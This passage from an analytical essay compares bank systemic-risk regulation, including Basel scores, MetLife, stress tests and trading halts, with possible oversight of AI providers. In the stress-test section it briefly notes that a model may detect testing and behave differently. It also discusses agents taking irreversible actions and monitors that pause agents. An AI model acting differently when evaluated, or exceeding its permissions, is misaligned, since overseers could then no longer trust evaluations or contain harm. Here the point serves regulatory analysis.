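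Weighting the categories equally is a judgement. If complexity counted for 40% of the score and the other categories for 15% each, the invented bank would score 205 and its capital surcharge would be only 1%. A bank can also lower its score by temporarily shrinking some activities before the end of the year, when supervisors take most of the measurements. The invented bank would need 2 billion euros less capital if it reduced one of its shares by slightly more than half a percentage point. In 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year to prevent this.

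Because the score measures a bank's share of the sample total, it doesn't change when all banks grow at the same rate. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, none would score higher, although the system might be much more fragile. The score also doesn't measure common exposure. Two banks that own the same bonds, and so are likely to fail together, score no higher than they would if their bonds were different.

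The Committee chose to measure how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. A safe bank and a reckless one can therefore have the same score. A similar choice in the United States led to a lawsuit.

### MetLife and the other non-banks

In 2012 the Financial Stability Oversight Council issued guidance on its procedure for non-banks. It would first look for companies with at least $50 billion in assets and one other warning sign, such as $20 billion of debt, and then examine each one more closely. In 2013 it designated the insurers AIG and Prudential Financial and the lending company GE Capital. In December 2014 it voted nine to one to add MetLife, the largest American life insurer. The dissenting member held the seat that the law reserved for an insurance expert.

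The Financial Stability Oversight Council argued that MetLife's failure could hurt the many financial firms that had lent to it or done other business with it. The Council also feared that customers might cash in their policies all at once, forcing MetLife to sell assets quickly, which would push down their prices. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Rosemary Collyer, a federal judge in Washington, struck down the company's designation as systemically important.

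Collyer gave three reasons. First, the Council had promised in its 2012 guidance to examine how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed that MetLife was already in distress and asked what would follow. Second, the guidance described a threat to financial stability as one severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy, but the Council never estimated what MetLife's creditors would lose. Third, the Council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. On this point, Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that the Environmental Protection Agency had to consider costs before deciding that a regulation was "appropriate".

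The missing estimate is the most serious of these faults. Suppose an insurer owes 60 billion dollars to 30 financial firms, which would recover 80% of it if the insurer failed. They would lose 12 billion dollars in total, an average of 400 million each. Regulators can't tell whether that loss threatens any of the firms just by adding up what the insurer owes, because it depends on how much capital each firm has and how unevenly the loss is spread.

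Regulators have good reason to assume distress. Before 2008 few people would have called AIG likely to fail, so a test that required evidence of weakness might have missed the most important case. The Basel Committee also leaves out the likelihood of failure. But the Council had said it would consider vulnerability, and it denied having changed its approach. It could have avoided this part of the ruling by first changing its guidance openly.

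The government appealed, but dropped the case in January 2018 under a new president. By then the Council had released GE Capital, in June 2016, and AIG, in September 2017. It released Prudential in October 2018, which left no non-bank under this kind of designation. Unlike the others, GE Capital had sold most of its business before its release. That may be a success for designation, since the stricter rules gave the company a reason to shrink, although its parent also had commercial reasons to leave finance. The Financial Stability Board dropped its own list of globally important insurers in 2022.

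New guidance in 2019 made it harder to designate a company. The Council would first try to deal with risky activities across an industry. If it then considered a single company, it would estimate the likelihood of distress and compare the benefits of designation with the costs. In November 2023, under another administration, the Council removed those requirements. At the start of 2026, it still had no non-banks under designation. In December 2025, its chairman, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had written that it would look harder at rules that hold back growth.

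The Council's 2012 designations of eight payment and clearing companies, made under a separate power, have been far less controversial. A clearing house's importance is easier to show because its members can usually say what they could not do without it. The case for MetLife's importance depended on a long chain of assumptions about lenders, customers and asset prices.

### A bank below the line

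In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which the stricter rules automatically applied to banking groups from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to apply to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. They were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed the bank that morning.

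Two days later the authorities used an exception for systemic risk that let the FDIC protect all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which was about half as large. The insurance limit would otherwise have left more than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits uncovered. The authorities therefore treated Silicon Valley Bank's failure as a systemic risk, although lawmakers had considered the bank too small for the strictest rules.

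The authorities were mainly afraid that customers would run on other regional banks, many of which also had large uninsured deposits and losses on bonds. Kaufman and Scott described this kind of reassessment. The guarantee is evidence of what officials feared that weekend, but it doesn't prove that a wider run would have happened without it.

A lower size threshold would have covered Silicon Valley Bank, but also many banks that could fail with little harm to anyone else. No threshold for individual size handles common exposure well. If ten banks with $100 billion each own the same bonds, a fall in the bonds' price can do as much damage as the failure of one trillion-dollar bank, yet only the larger bank is above a $250 billion threshold. The same problem arises in AI when many small products depend on one model.

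### The AI Act's test

The EU's AI Act combines a numerical threshold with decisions on individual models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls under the systemic-risk rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single arithmetic steps.

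A common rule of thumb is that training FLOPs equal about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOPs, just below the 10^25 threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens instead would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOPs and put it above the threshold, although users might not notice any difference.

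Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, writes that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOPs. The highest is 100,000 times the lowest, which suggests that nobody had a reliable way to judge a model's danger from its FLOPs. An influential July 2023 paper had proposed 10^26 as a simple way to identify potentially dangerous models, and Kutterer finds it unclear how the EU's lower threshold relates to that proposal.

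Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designating individual models. Palumbo divides them into capability and reach. The first five cover the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, and performance in tests. The last two are about users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it, and the Commission can consider the number of registered end-users.

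Developers whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. Kutterer compares this with the EU's rules for dominant digital "gatekeepers", which allow a similar rebuttal, whereas a large platform that disputes its designation under the Digital Services Act has to go to court. Kutterer suggests that lawmakers may have let AI developers contest the classification because they knew little about the systemic risks of such models. Hacker and colleagues argue that even under Article 51, advanced capabilities aren't enough to classify a model as a systemic risk, since a model with near-perfect safeguards might not pose one. If the Commission accepted that, it would have to judge how likely harm is as well as how bad it could be, as the American Council had promised to do for non-banks.

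Critics say the compute threshold measures the wrong thing. Hacker and colleagues point out that it can miss a small model on which critical infrastructure depends and include a huge model that hardly anyone uses. Suppose 150 of a country's 200 hospitals rely on a model that took 10^24 FLOPs to train. The model would fall well below both the compute threshold and the threshold of 10,000 business users. Counting business users also gives a hospital the same weight as a florist. The Commission could still try to designate the model for its impact, but Article 3(65) would probably prevent this because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities.

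The compute threshold also becomes less accurate as methods improve. Kutterer noted that small models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones, and expected any FLOP threshold to "decay over time". The Commission can change the threshold, and Hacker and colleagues say it is already under scrutiny. Raising it would take some models off the list without making them safer.

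Before a model is released, a regulator can't count its users, and it can't test the model's capabilities until there is a model to test. But a developer has to plan computing power in advance, so it can usually tell before training ends whether the model will cross the FLOP threshold. The Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. This early notice is the best argument for the threshold, at least for dangers such as help with weapons, which don't depend on wide use.

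The argument is much weaker for dependence, which builds up over months or years and can be measured by a regulator as it grows. The EU already uses reach in the Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission is considering whether to designate ChatGPT Search under that law, and Hacker and colleagues approve of it doing so. But that test counts individual users, so it too would miss a model that 150 hospitals use behind the scenes.

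The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

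The Commission has been enforcing the rules for only a few months, so it is too early to know how it will treat rebuttals or whether it will use Annex XIII to designate a smaller model. A company could challenge such a designation in court, and the MetLife case suggests that the Commission would be vulnerable on its evidence of the model's impact. The Commission can easily prove that training used more than 10^25 FLOPs, but it would find it much harder to prove that a smaller model has an equivalent impact, especially if it had only a list of the model's users and no estimate of how much a failure would harm them.

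### Critical suppliers to finance

Financial regulators have begun to designate technology companies for the services that banks and insurers buy from them. In the EU, they do this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, considering which financial firms rely on a supplier, what those firms use it for and how easily they could replace it. Much of the data comes from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms have to keep.

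National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) reports that the EU has designated 19 suppliers. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom.

The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Parliament created it in 2023, and the rules came into force in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), a supplier can qualify if disruption to its services could endanger the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups.

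On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026) notes that the new group extends beyond cloud computing to investment technology and payments. The law doesn't limit the number of designations, but the government expects the number to stay small.

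The UK regime oversees only the particular services that are systemic for finance, so regulators don't have to decide whether to designate large investment managers as whole companies, as American officials once considered doing. BlackRock, one of the world's largest investment managers, mentioned Aladdin in its response to its UK designation. It has supplied this platform to other financial institutions for more than 20 years. If Aladdin is the service in question, regulators only have to show that many firms depend on it, and needn't predict what would happen if all of BlackRock failed.

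The narrow scope may also explain why the first four companies all welcomed designation in public. MetLife, which faced supervision of its whole business and possibly higher capital requirements, challenged its designation in court.

None of the nine companies designated in the UK is primarily a developer of AI models, although Google and Microsoft also supply AI models. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to join the list by the end of 2026. They wrote that Parliament's Treasury Committee would designate them, but the committee can only make recommendations, and HM Treasury, the finance ministry, decides. In January the committee recommended designating the AI and cloud providers that matter most to finance. After the July designations, it said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use grows.

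The current list leaves a gap when a bank uses an AI model through a designated cloud company. Regulators can examine whether the cloud service is resilient, but a fault in the model may come from a developer they don't oversee. These chains of suppliers can be long. Form3 told Wraight that it runs its payment service on several clouds at once, so a bank that uses Form3 also depends on those cloud companies, though it may have no contract with them.

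### What a score for AI providers could measure

The five categories used for banks are a starting point for measuring dependence on AI providers. The table sketches what each could mean for AI.

| Bank category | Possible measure for an AI provider | Source of data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Requests handled, or computing power used to answer them | Provider's records | A joke and a drug dose each count as one request |
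| Interconnectedness | Critical services that use its models, directly or through another supplier | Registers of technology contracts | Sectors outside finance may have no register |
| Substitutability | Time that users need to switch, and rivals' spare capacity | Switching drills and records of outages | One hospital can switch more easily than all of them at once |
| Complexity | Tools and accounts that the provider's agents can use | Records of permissions | No agreed unit of measurement |
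| Cross-border activity | Share of use outside the home country | Billing records | May have little to do with the harm from a failure |

Regulators could measure size and cross-border activity now if providers had to report them, except for models that people download and run themselves. In EU finance, regulators can already use the contract registers to measure part of interconnectedness. Measuring substitutability would require new tests, but it probably matters most in an outage. Regulators can't yet score complexity, which in banking indicates how hard a failed institution is to wind down, because researchers would first have to establish what makes a failed AI service hard to replace or repair.

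Copying the Basel formula for AI would also be misleading because the formula measures each firm's share of an industry, however important that industry is. If five AI developers split the market equally, each would have 20%, or 2,000 basis points, far above the 130-point threshold for banks, even if hardly anyone used AI for anything important. A share of the world's banking is meaningful because regulators already agree that banking as a whole is systemic.

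The better denominator is the number of critical services. Suppose only ten of the 200 hospitals use AI to manage admissions, and one provider supplies six of them. It has 60% of the market, but only 3% of hospitals depend on it. A few years later, 150 hospitals use AI and the provider supplies 45. Its market share has halved to 30%, while the share of hospitals that depend on it has risen to 22.5%. A regulator responsible for keeping hospitals open should now be much more worried, even though a competition regulator might be less worried.

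Even this measure would treat providers as if they failed separately. The studies of correlated errors found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so three providers with 20% of hospitals each might be almost as dangerous as one with 60%. Regulators would have to test providers' models together to find shared mistakes, because no company can report them from its own records.

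### Who has the mandate to define the system

Measuring a provider's importance requires first deciding which systems matter. In finance, legislators have largely done this. EU law defines systemic risk for the European Systemic Risk Board, and Congress told the US Financial Stability Oversight Council to protect the country's financial stability. Palumbo found that the EU's digital laws are much less clear about which systems they protect.

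Palumbo is concerned that companies and the Commission will have to settle political questions that lawmakers left open. For example, a platform that restricts false but legal posts because they could affect an election is weighing its users' freedom of expression against the public's interest in a fair vote. A developer makes a similar choice when it decides which harms to "society as a whole" deserve attention. Palumbo points out that companies have a commercial interest in how these questions are settled. He also notes that some scholars read the Digital Services Act more narrowly, as not requiring platforms to impose new restrictions on particular kinds of legal speech.

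In *Meroni*, a case from the 1950s, the EU's Court of Justice limited the powers that European institutions can delegate to private bodies. Under the doctrine that grew from it, political choices belong to the legislature. Palumbo thinks lawyers need to examine whether companies or the Commission now make choices under the AI Act that only legislators should make. He doesn't conclude that the Act breaks this rule, and he says the doctrine remains unclear in places.

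Hacker and colleagues summarise an article by Palumbo that contrasts the EU's digital laws with financial regulation, which has clearer mandates and published indicators. The contrast is fair, but it can make finance look more democratic than it is. The Basel Committee is unelected, and its choice of equal weights helps decide how much capital the world's largest banks need. Its standards become binding only when national or EU authorities adopt them, but those authorities have good reason not to reopen a deal that took years to negotiate.

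The UK gives the decision to elected politicians. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains that the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate and which to release, while the regulators review the list and make recommendations. Voters can hold ministers responsible for those decisions. But ministers also want technology companies to invest in the country, and the American experience suggests that a list can change quickly with the government. The Council went from four designated non-banks to none in less than three years, and two of the releases came after a new president took office.

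For AI, legislators could name the systems they want to protect, such as hospitals, payments and elections, and let the regulator for each one measure how much that system depends on AI providers. A provider might then be important for hospitals but not for elections, a difference that a single score would hide. This approach would work much less well for structural risk, because regulators can designate every company in a race but not the competition between them, which creates the pressure to move fast.

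## Which duties and safeguards carry over from banks to AI

Designation makes a system safer only if the rules that come with it change how an institution behaves or what happens when it fails. For large banks, these rules include extra capital, stress tests and plans for winding the bank down. Exchanges must halt trading when prices fall too fast. Each tool acts on a particular mechanism, so one that limits contagion may do nothing about a race between competitors.

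### Capital buffers

Capital limits contagion, and a surcharge requires global banks to hold more of it because their failure would do the most damage. Authorities also require a countercyclical capital buffer, usually up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, while credit is growing fast, and release it when losses occur.

Releasing the buffer can prevent a sharp fall in lending. Suppose a bank has 200 billion euros of risk-weighted assets and has to hold capital equal to 12% of them. It has exactly that, 24 billion, and then loses 4 billion. To get back to 12% without raising money, it would have to cut its assets by about 33 billion, mostly by lending less. If the authorities lower the requirement to 10%, it doesn't have to cut anything. This weakens the feedback loop in which all banks shrink at the same time.

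Spain had tried something similar from 2000 by making banks set aside more money in good years. Banks that had set more aside cut their lending less during the crisis. But the sums were far too small to cover the losses on Spanish property, and in 2012 Spain borrowed about 41 billion euros from other euro-area countries to repair its banks.

The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020. Government support for borrowers then kept loan losses low, so the pandemic hardly tested whether the release worked. Banks in several countries also avoided using their other buffers, partly for fear that investors would see it as weakness. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Bank of England proposed making it easier for banks to run down their capital after a crisis. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial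 stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reported that the plan would also lower the minimum ratio of capital to total assets by about 0.2 percentage points for large, mainly domestic banks, or about £1 billion for a bank with £500 billion of assets. The Bank of England warned at the same time that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce UK output by up to 2.2 percentage points.

### Whether AI harm has an equivalent of capital

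Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents can have no equivalent of bank capital. A bank's losses are all in money, so one sum can cover them, whereas an agent might expose private records, pay the wrong person and break a rule in a single session. Capital also covers a loss wherever it arises, but extra reviewers cannot make up for a missing backup. Finally, later income can make up for a financial loss but cannot restore the secrecy of a leaked database.

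They support the last point with a theorem. In their example, an operator wants the average loss in the worst 1% of an agent's sessions to stay below $2,500. In the worst scenario they consider, 0.59% of sessions include an irreversible action that costs at least $50,000. These sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $29,500. In their simulation, where such actions often cost much more, the average loss is about $148,000. Reviewing the agent's work and undoing its mistakes reduces only the recoverable losses. The operator can meet the limit only by making about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible, for example by denying the agent certain permissions.

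This result assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. But a person who has to approve a payment before it leaves the bank can stop it. Using the simulated figure and ignoring other losses, a check that stopped 98.3% of irreversible actions in time would reduce the average loss to $2,500. If such a check counts as prevention, the theorem still holds, but it then means little more than that a safeguard has to work before the harm occurs.

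That is still good advice, because a 98.3% success rate is hard to achieve. People who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them, and attackers design requests to look routine. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's illustrations, a million sessions a year lead to about 660 irreversible events, and a check with that success rate would still let 11 through. Operators can also make fewer actions irreversible by holding payments to new recipients for a day or keeping deleted files for a month. This is somewhat slower and doesn't help with leaked secrets.

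A bank's capital mainly keeps it open while it takes losses, though it doesn't repair all the harm the bank does. A service that depends on AI can have a similar buffer. Suppose a hospital uses AI to handle 200 admissions a day, staff could handle 150 by hand, and up to 200 patients could safely wait. In an outage, the backlog would grow by 50 patients a day, so the hospital could cope for four days. A regulator could require hospitals to be able to cope for longer if many of them share a supplier, much as the capital surcharge requires more capital from systemically important banks. It could also raise the requirement as staff lose practice at doing the work by hand. The hospital would have to keep training people for work that AI normally does.

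Financial requirements can also change AI providers' incentives. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest "skin-in-the-game" requirements to give providers a stake in the outcome. If a provider with 2 billion euros of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing 10 billion of damage, the expected damage is 100 million a year, but the provider can expect to pay only 20 million because it can't lose more than its assets. Having to insure the other 8 billion would make it take the remaining 80 million into account. The committee notes that the law would first have to make clear who is responsible when AI causes harm. It also warns that insurers might build up large, concentrated risks by selling this protection.

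### Stress tests

In early 2009 investors could not tell which American banks would survive, so the Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest banking groups would lose over two years in a deeper recession. They published each bank's results on 7 May. Losses could reach about $600 billion, and ten banks needed another $75 billion of capital in total, including $34 billion for Bank of America. The Treasury promised to provide whatever private investors would not. Most of the banks raised the money privately, though the car lender GMAC needed more public money.

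Publishing the figures addressed the reassessment that Kaufman and Scott described, in which lenders flee every bank that resembles a failed one. Confidence recovered, but the promise of public money and the Federal Reserve's emergency lending also helped, so it is hard to say how much was due to the test. Later tests show that a poor scenario can mislead. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed the European test in July 2011 and had to be broken up that October. The scenario had not included a default by Greece. Silicon Valley Bank did not yet have to take the American test when it failed in 2023, but the test might not have helped, because its main scenarios had assumed falling interest rates.

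The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called in January 2026 for tests of how financial firms would cope with market shocks from automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* (2026) reports that more than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI and that the committee accused regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank of England rejected the accusation in an April letter, saying it was working with other countries on how trading agents might herd and worsen a sell-off, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

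The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов* reports that the central bank is also using these simulations to explore whether agents' objectives could take public policy goals into account. An agent whose objectives included market stability might hold back when others rushed to sell. But a firm that used such an agent when its rivals didn't would sell last and at the worst price, so firms would probably adopt them only if a rule required every firm to.

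In November the Bank of England announced a more conventional exercise. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario with the most advanced AI models. In a survey by the regulators, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of such models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Regulators also planned a December rehearsal of their own response to several simultaneous AI-related incidents. In October the industry had simulated losing a global cloud provider.

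The 2027 test measures how quickly banks can restore their services, whereas the American test of 2009 measured how much money they would need. There is also less reason to publish each bank's result, since attackers could use it to find weaknesses. Such a test can therefore improve preparation but does less to help customers or investors tell strong firms from weak ones.

Testing AI systems themselves raises further problems, because attackers adapt to a system's defences, whereas a recession doesn't adapt to a bank's. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Nagaraj and Lee see no equivalent in banking, although banks do shrink parts of their business before supervisors measure them. Bank managers know they are doing this, but a developer may not know that its model is behaving better than usual.

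Tests of one agent at a time can also miss shared risk. When Nagaraj and Lee made several dangers moderately worse at once, a previously adequate set of safeguards breached every limit, by 1.5 to 2.3 times. When they instead raised the correlation between agents from 0.55 to 0.80, it breached none, because the limits applied to single sessions. A regulator worried about monoculture would have to test many users together. For example, it could have every hospital in a region rehearse losing the same model at the same time, and count the patients none of them could admit.

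### Trading halts

US exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6% in a day. A halt interrupts the feedback loop of falling prices and forced sales. It also gives buyers time to notice which shares have become cheap.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed how quickly automated trading can set off this loop. According to the two US market regulators, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its selling speed to recent trading volume, without regard to price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

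An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the contract's price stopped falling and began to recover. Individual shares had no such safeguard. Some traded for a cent, and others briefly traded for $100,000. The market-wide halt required a 10% fall, so it never took effect. The Dow lost almost 1,000 points at its lowest and recovered most of them within about twenty minutes.

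Regulators responded by adding halts for individual shares, but these can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 such halts, and traders struggled to value funds when some of the shares inside them had stopped trading. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Investors hurried to sell before the markets closed. The rule closed the markets on two of its first four days, and the regulator withdrew it. Cecchetti and colleagues want halts to cover more of the market and to happen more often as AI spreads, perhaps with AI operating them. They advise regulators to choose triggers that account for this rush to sell, and to avoid driving trading to other countries.

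The AI counterpart is an automatic pause for agents that behave strangely. If an agent takes 20 actions a second and a monitor needs 30 seconds to detect a problem, the agent takes 600 actions before the pause. Limiting the agent to one action a second reduces this to 30 with the same monitor. Such a limit is useful because people cannot review every action. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that "relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic, according to Cyprus Mail.

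A trading halt leaves investors with the assets they already owned, but pausing an agent that processes payments also stops the payments, causing the outage that regulators wanted to avoid. A narrower pause may work better, such as one that blocks large transfers to new accounts but lets wages through. The flash crash also suggests that pauses need coordination, because pausing trading in the futures contract did not protect the shares. Agents from different companies may use the same accounts and files, and no single operator can pause them all.

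### Wind-down plans

A wind-down plan, or living will, weakens the expectation of a rescue, because a government with a workable alternative can more believably refuse to rescue a bank. The Dodd-Frank Act requires large US banks to write such plans, and in 2016 regulators rejected those of five major banks as not credible. For a global bank, the usual plan is to wipe out the shareholders and turn certain bonds into shares over a weekend, so that the bank can open on Monday with new owners and enough capital.

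Switzerland had such a plan for Credit Suisse. After years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew well over 100 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last three months of 2022. Another run followed in March 2023, although the bank still met its capital requirements. On 19 March the authorities set the plan aside and arranged for UBS, a rival, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The central bank offered very large emergency loans, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The regulator also cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds, while shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders do, received the purchase price.

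Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, argued that carrying out the plan would have risked an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board concluded later that year that the plan had been a workable alternative, but it found problems with American securities law and with access to enough cash afterwards. Nobody can know which view was right. The episode shows that officials with one weekend to decide may prefer a merger to a plan that nobody has tried on such a large bank. The merger also left Switzerland with a single bank that had assets of about twice the country's annual output and would be even harder to let fail.

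A plan for an AI provider would have to let someone else run its models. That requires a copy of each model, the software and safety filters around it, computing contracts that survive a bankruptcy, staff who know the system, and money to keep the service running. The model copies would need strong protection against theft. If the service costs 30 million euros a month to run and hospitals need four months to switch, the provider would have to set aside 120 million euros.

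Users of AI services also need exit plans, which the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires of financial firms for important technology services. But if fifty banks each plan to switch to the same rival, and it has room for only ten, most of the plans would fail if all the banks had to switch at once, even though none is wrong by itself. A supervisor would therefore have to review the plans together.

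Regulators need a different plan when they withdraw a model because it is dangerous, since they don't want to keep it running. Users could go back to an older version without the same flaw, or switch to another company's model that they have already tested. Without such an alternative, officials would face a choice like the one in Switzerland, and might let the dangerous model run for another month or move all its users to the largest competitor.

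### Limits on concentration

Bank regulators limit how much a bank may lend to a single borrower. A 2014 Basel standard generally sets the limit at 25% of a bank's core capital, or 15% when one global bank lends to another. This protects each lender against contagion, but it doesn't limit how many banks lend to the same borrower.

A rule that no company may use one AI model for more than half of its critical work would have the same gap, because every company could choose the same two models. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this shared risk, and that reducing it requires limiting shared dependence before anything goes wrong. The limit would have to apply across the system, for example by capping the share of a region's hospitals that rely on one model. Regulators could charge the provider a fee that rises with its share, as the surcharge on global banks does, instead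 of forbidding more hospitals to sign up.

Limiting how many hospitals use the same model could lead to many more mistakes. If the popular model makes mistakes with 1% of patients and the alternative with 2%, moving 30 hospitals with 200 admissions a day to the alternative means about 60 more mistakes every day. In return, the region gets protection against an outage that may come once in several years. The case for a limit is strongest where the alternatives are nearly as good and the main danger is an outage. Models from different companies share too many errors for a limit to protect much against bad judgement. Cecchetti and colleagues expect competition policy to struggle too, because network effects push technology markets towards concentration.

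### Bodies that coordinate countries

Bank capital rules offer a precedent for ending a race between competitors. In the 1980s, American banks complained that tighter rules at home would hand business to Japanese banks, which had much less capital. The United States and the United Kingdom agreed on common rules in 1987, with the implied threat of applying them to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan and other countries then joined, and in 1988 the Basel Committee set a common minimum for capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets. The standard was less equal than it looked because Japanese banks could count part of the gains on shares they had not sold as capital. Even so, banks could no longer argue that they would be ruined by being the only cautious ones.

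Access to large markets or advanced chips might provide similar leverage in AI. Checking compliance would be harder than in banking, because an AI company can hide the pace of its research more easily than a bank can hide its capital, which appears in its accounts.

The G20, a group of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to coordinate this kind of work. The board has no legal power over its members and relies on shared standards and on countries reviewing each other. Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, used it as a model for AI governance in *The AI power paradox* (2023). They called their approach "technoprudential", after "macroprudential". Eurasia Group defines the aim as identifying and reducing risks to global stability before they materialise, without stifling innovation.

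*Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposes a scientific panel like the one on climate change, controls between the United States and China similar to those on weapons, and a Geotechnology Stability Board. GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* defends the comparison with finance by pointing out that the United States, China and Europe work together on finance despite their conflicts, because the financial system is too important to let break. However, these governments broadly agree on what a working financial system does. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves point out that climate policy has a single overriding goal and AI policy doesn't, which makes a board for AI harder to design than one for finance.

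The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025, together with a regular dialogue on AI governance, according to Cecchetti and colleagues. AI still has no equivalent of the Financial Stability Board. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency for the most advanced AI. It also notes that governments created the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because both that agency and the Financial Stability Board were created after a crisis.

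The Financial Stability Board has warned G20 officials about the cyber risks of advanced models, according to Muncaster's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In October it published twelve practices for financial firms that adopt AI. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the board dropped its July advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents don't reason like people. These practices may make banks more careful users of AI, but they don't bind the companies that develop the models.

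### What the measures of 2026 act on

Most of the measures that governments and AI companies announced in 2026 apply to one firm at a time. For comparison, the table also includes a joint limit on pace, which nobody has adopted.

| Measure | Effect on each firm | Effect on shared incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | May find dangers that staff missed or played down | Small, unless rivals use them to check an agreement |
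| White House accord | Promises internal controls and audits | Small, because it has no penalties and no limit on speed |
| State transparency laws | Require safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Rivals bear similar costs, but can still race |
| UK oversight of critical suppliers | Makes particular services more resilient | Small |
| A company's own pause | Reduces the danger from that company | None, and rivals may catch up |
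| A joint limit on pace (not adopted) | Slows every firm | Removes much of the reward for going faster |

A law that regulates firms individually can still change the incentives they share, because it removes the advantage of skipping a precaution. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. If a state also required independent audits, every developer under its jurisdiction would have to pay for them, so a careful company would no longer be at a disadvantage for doing so. But firms could still race in areas the auditors don't examine.

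Evaluators could become more important. A company that agrees to slow down needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and evaluators already working inside each company could check. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far promised to admit evaluators as part of their own safety efforts, which is not the same as agreeing on pace. To support such an agreement, the evaluators would need permission to report how much computing power a company uses for research, and someone to report it to.

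In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would vet advanced models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. The power to slow the industry would act directly on the race, at least among the companies the body covered.

### Where bank rules fit AI poorly

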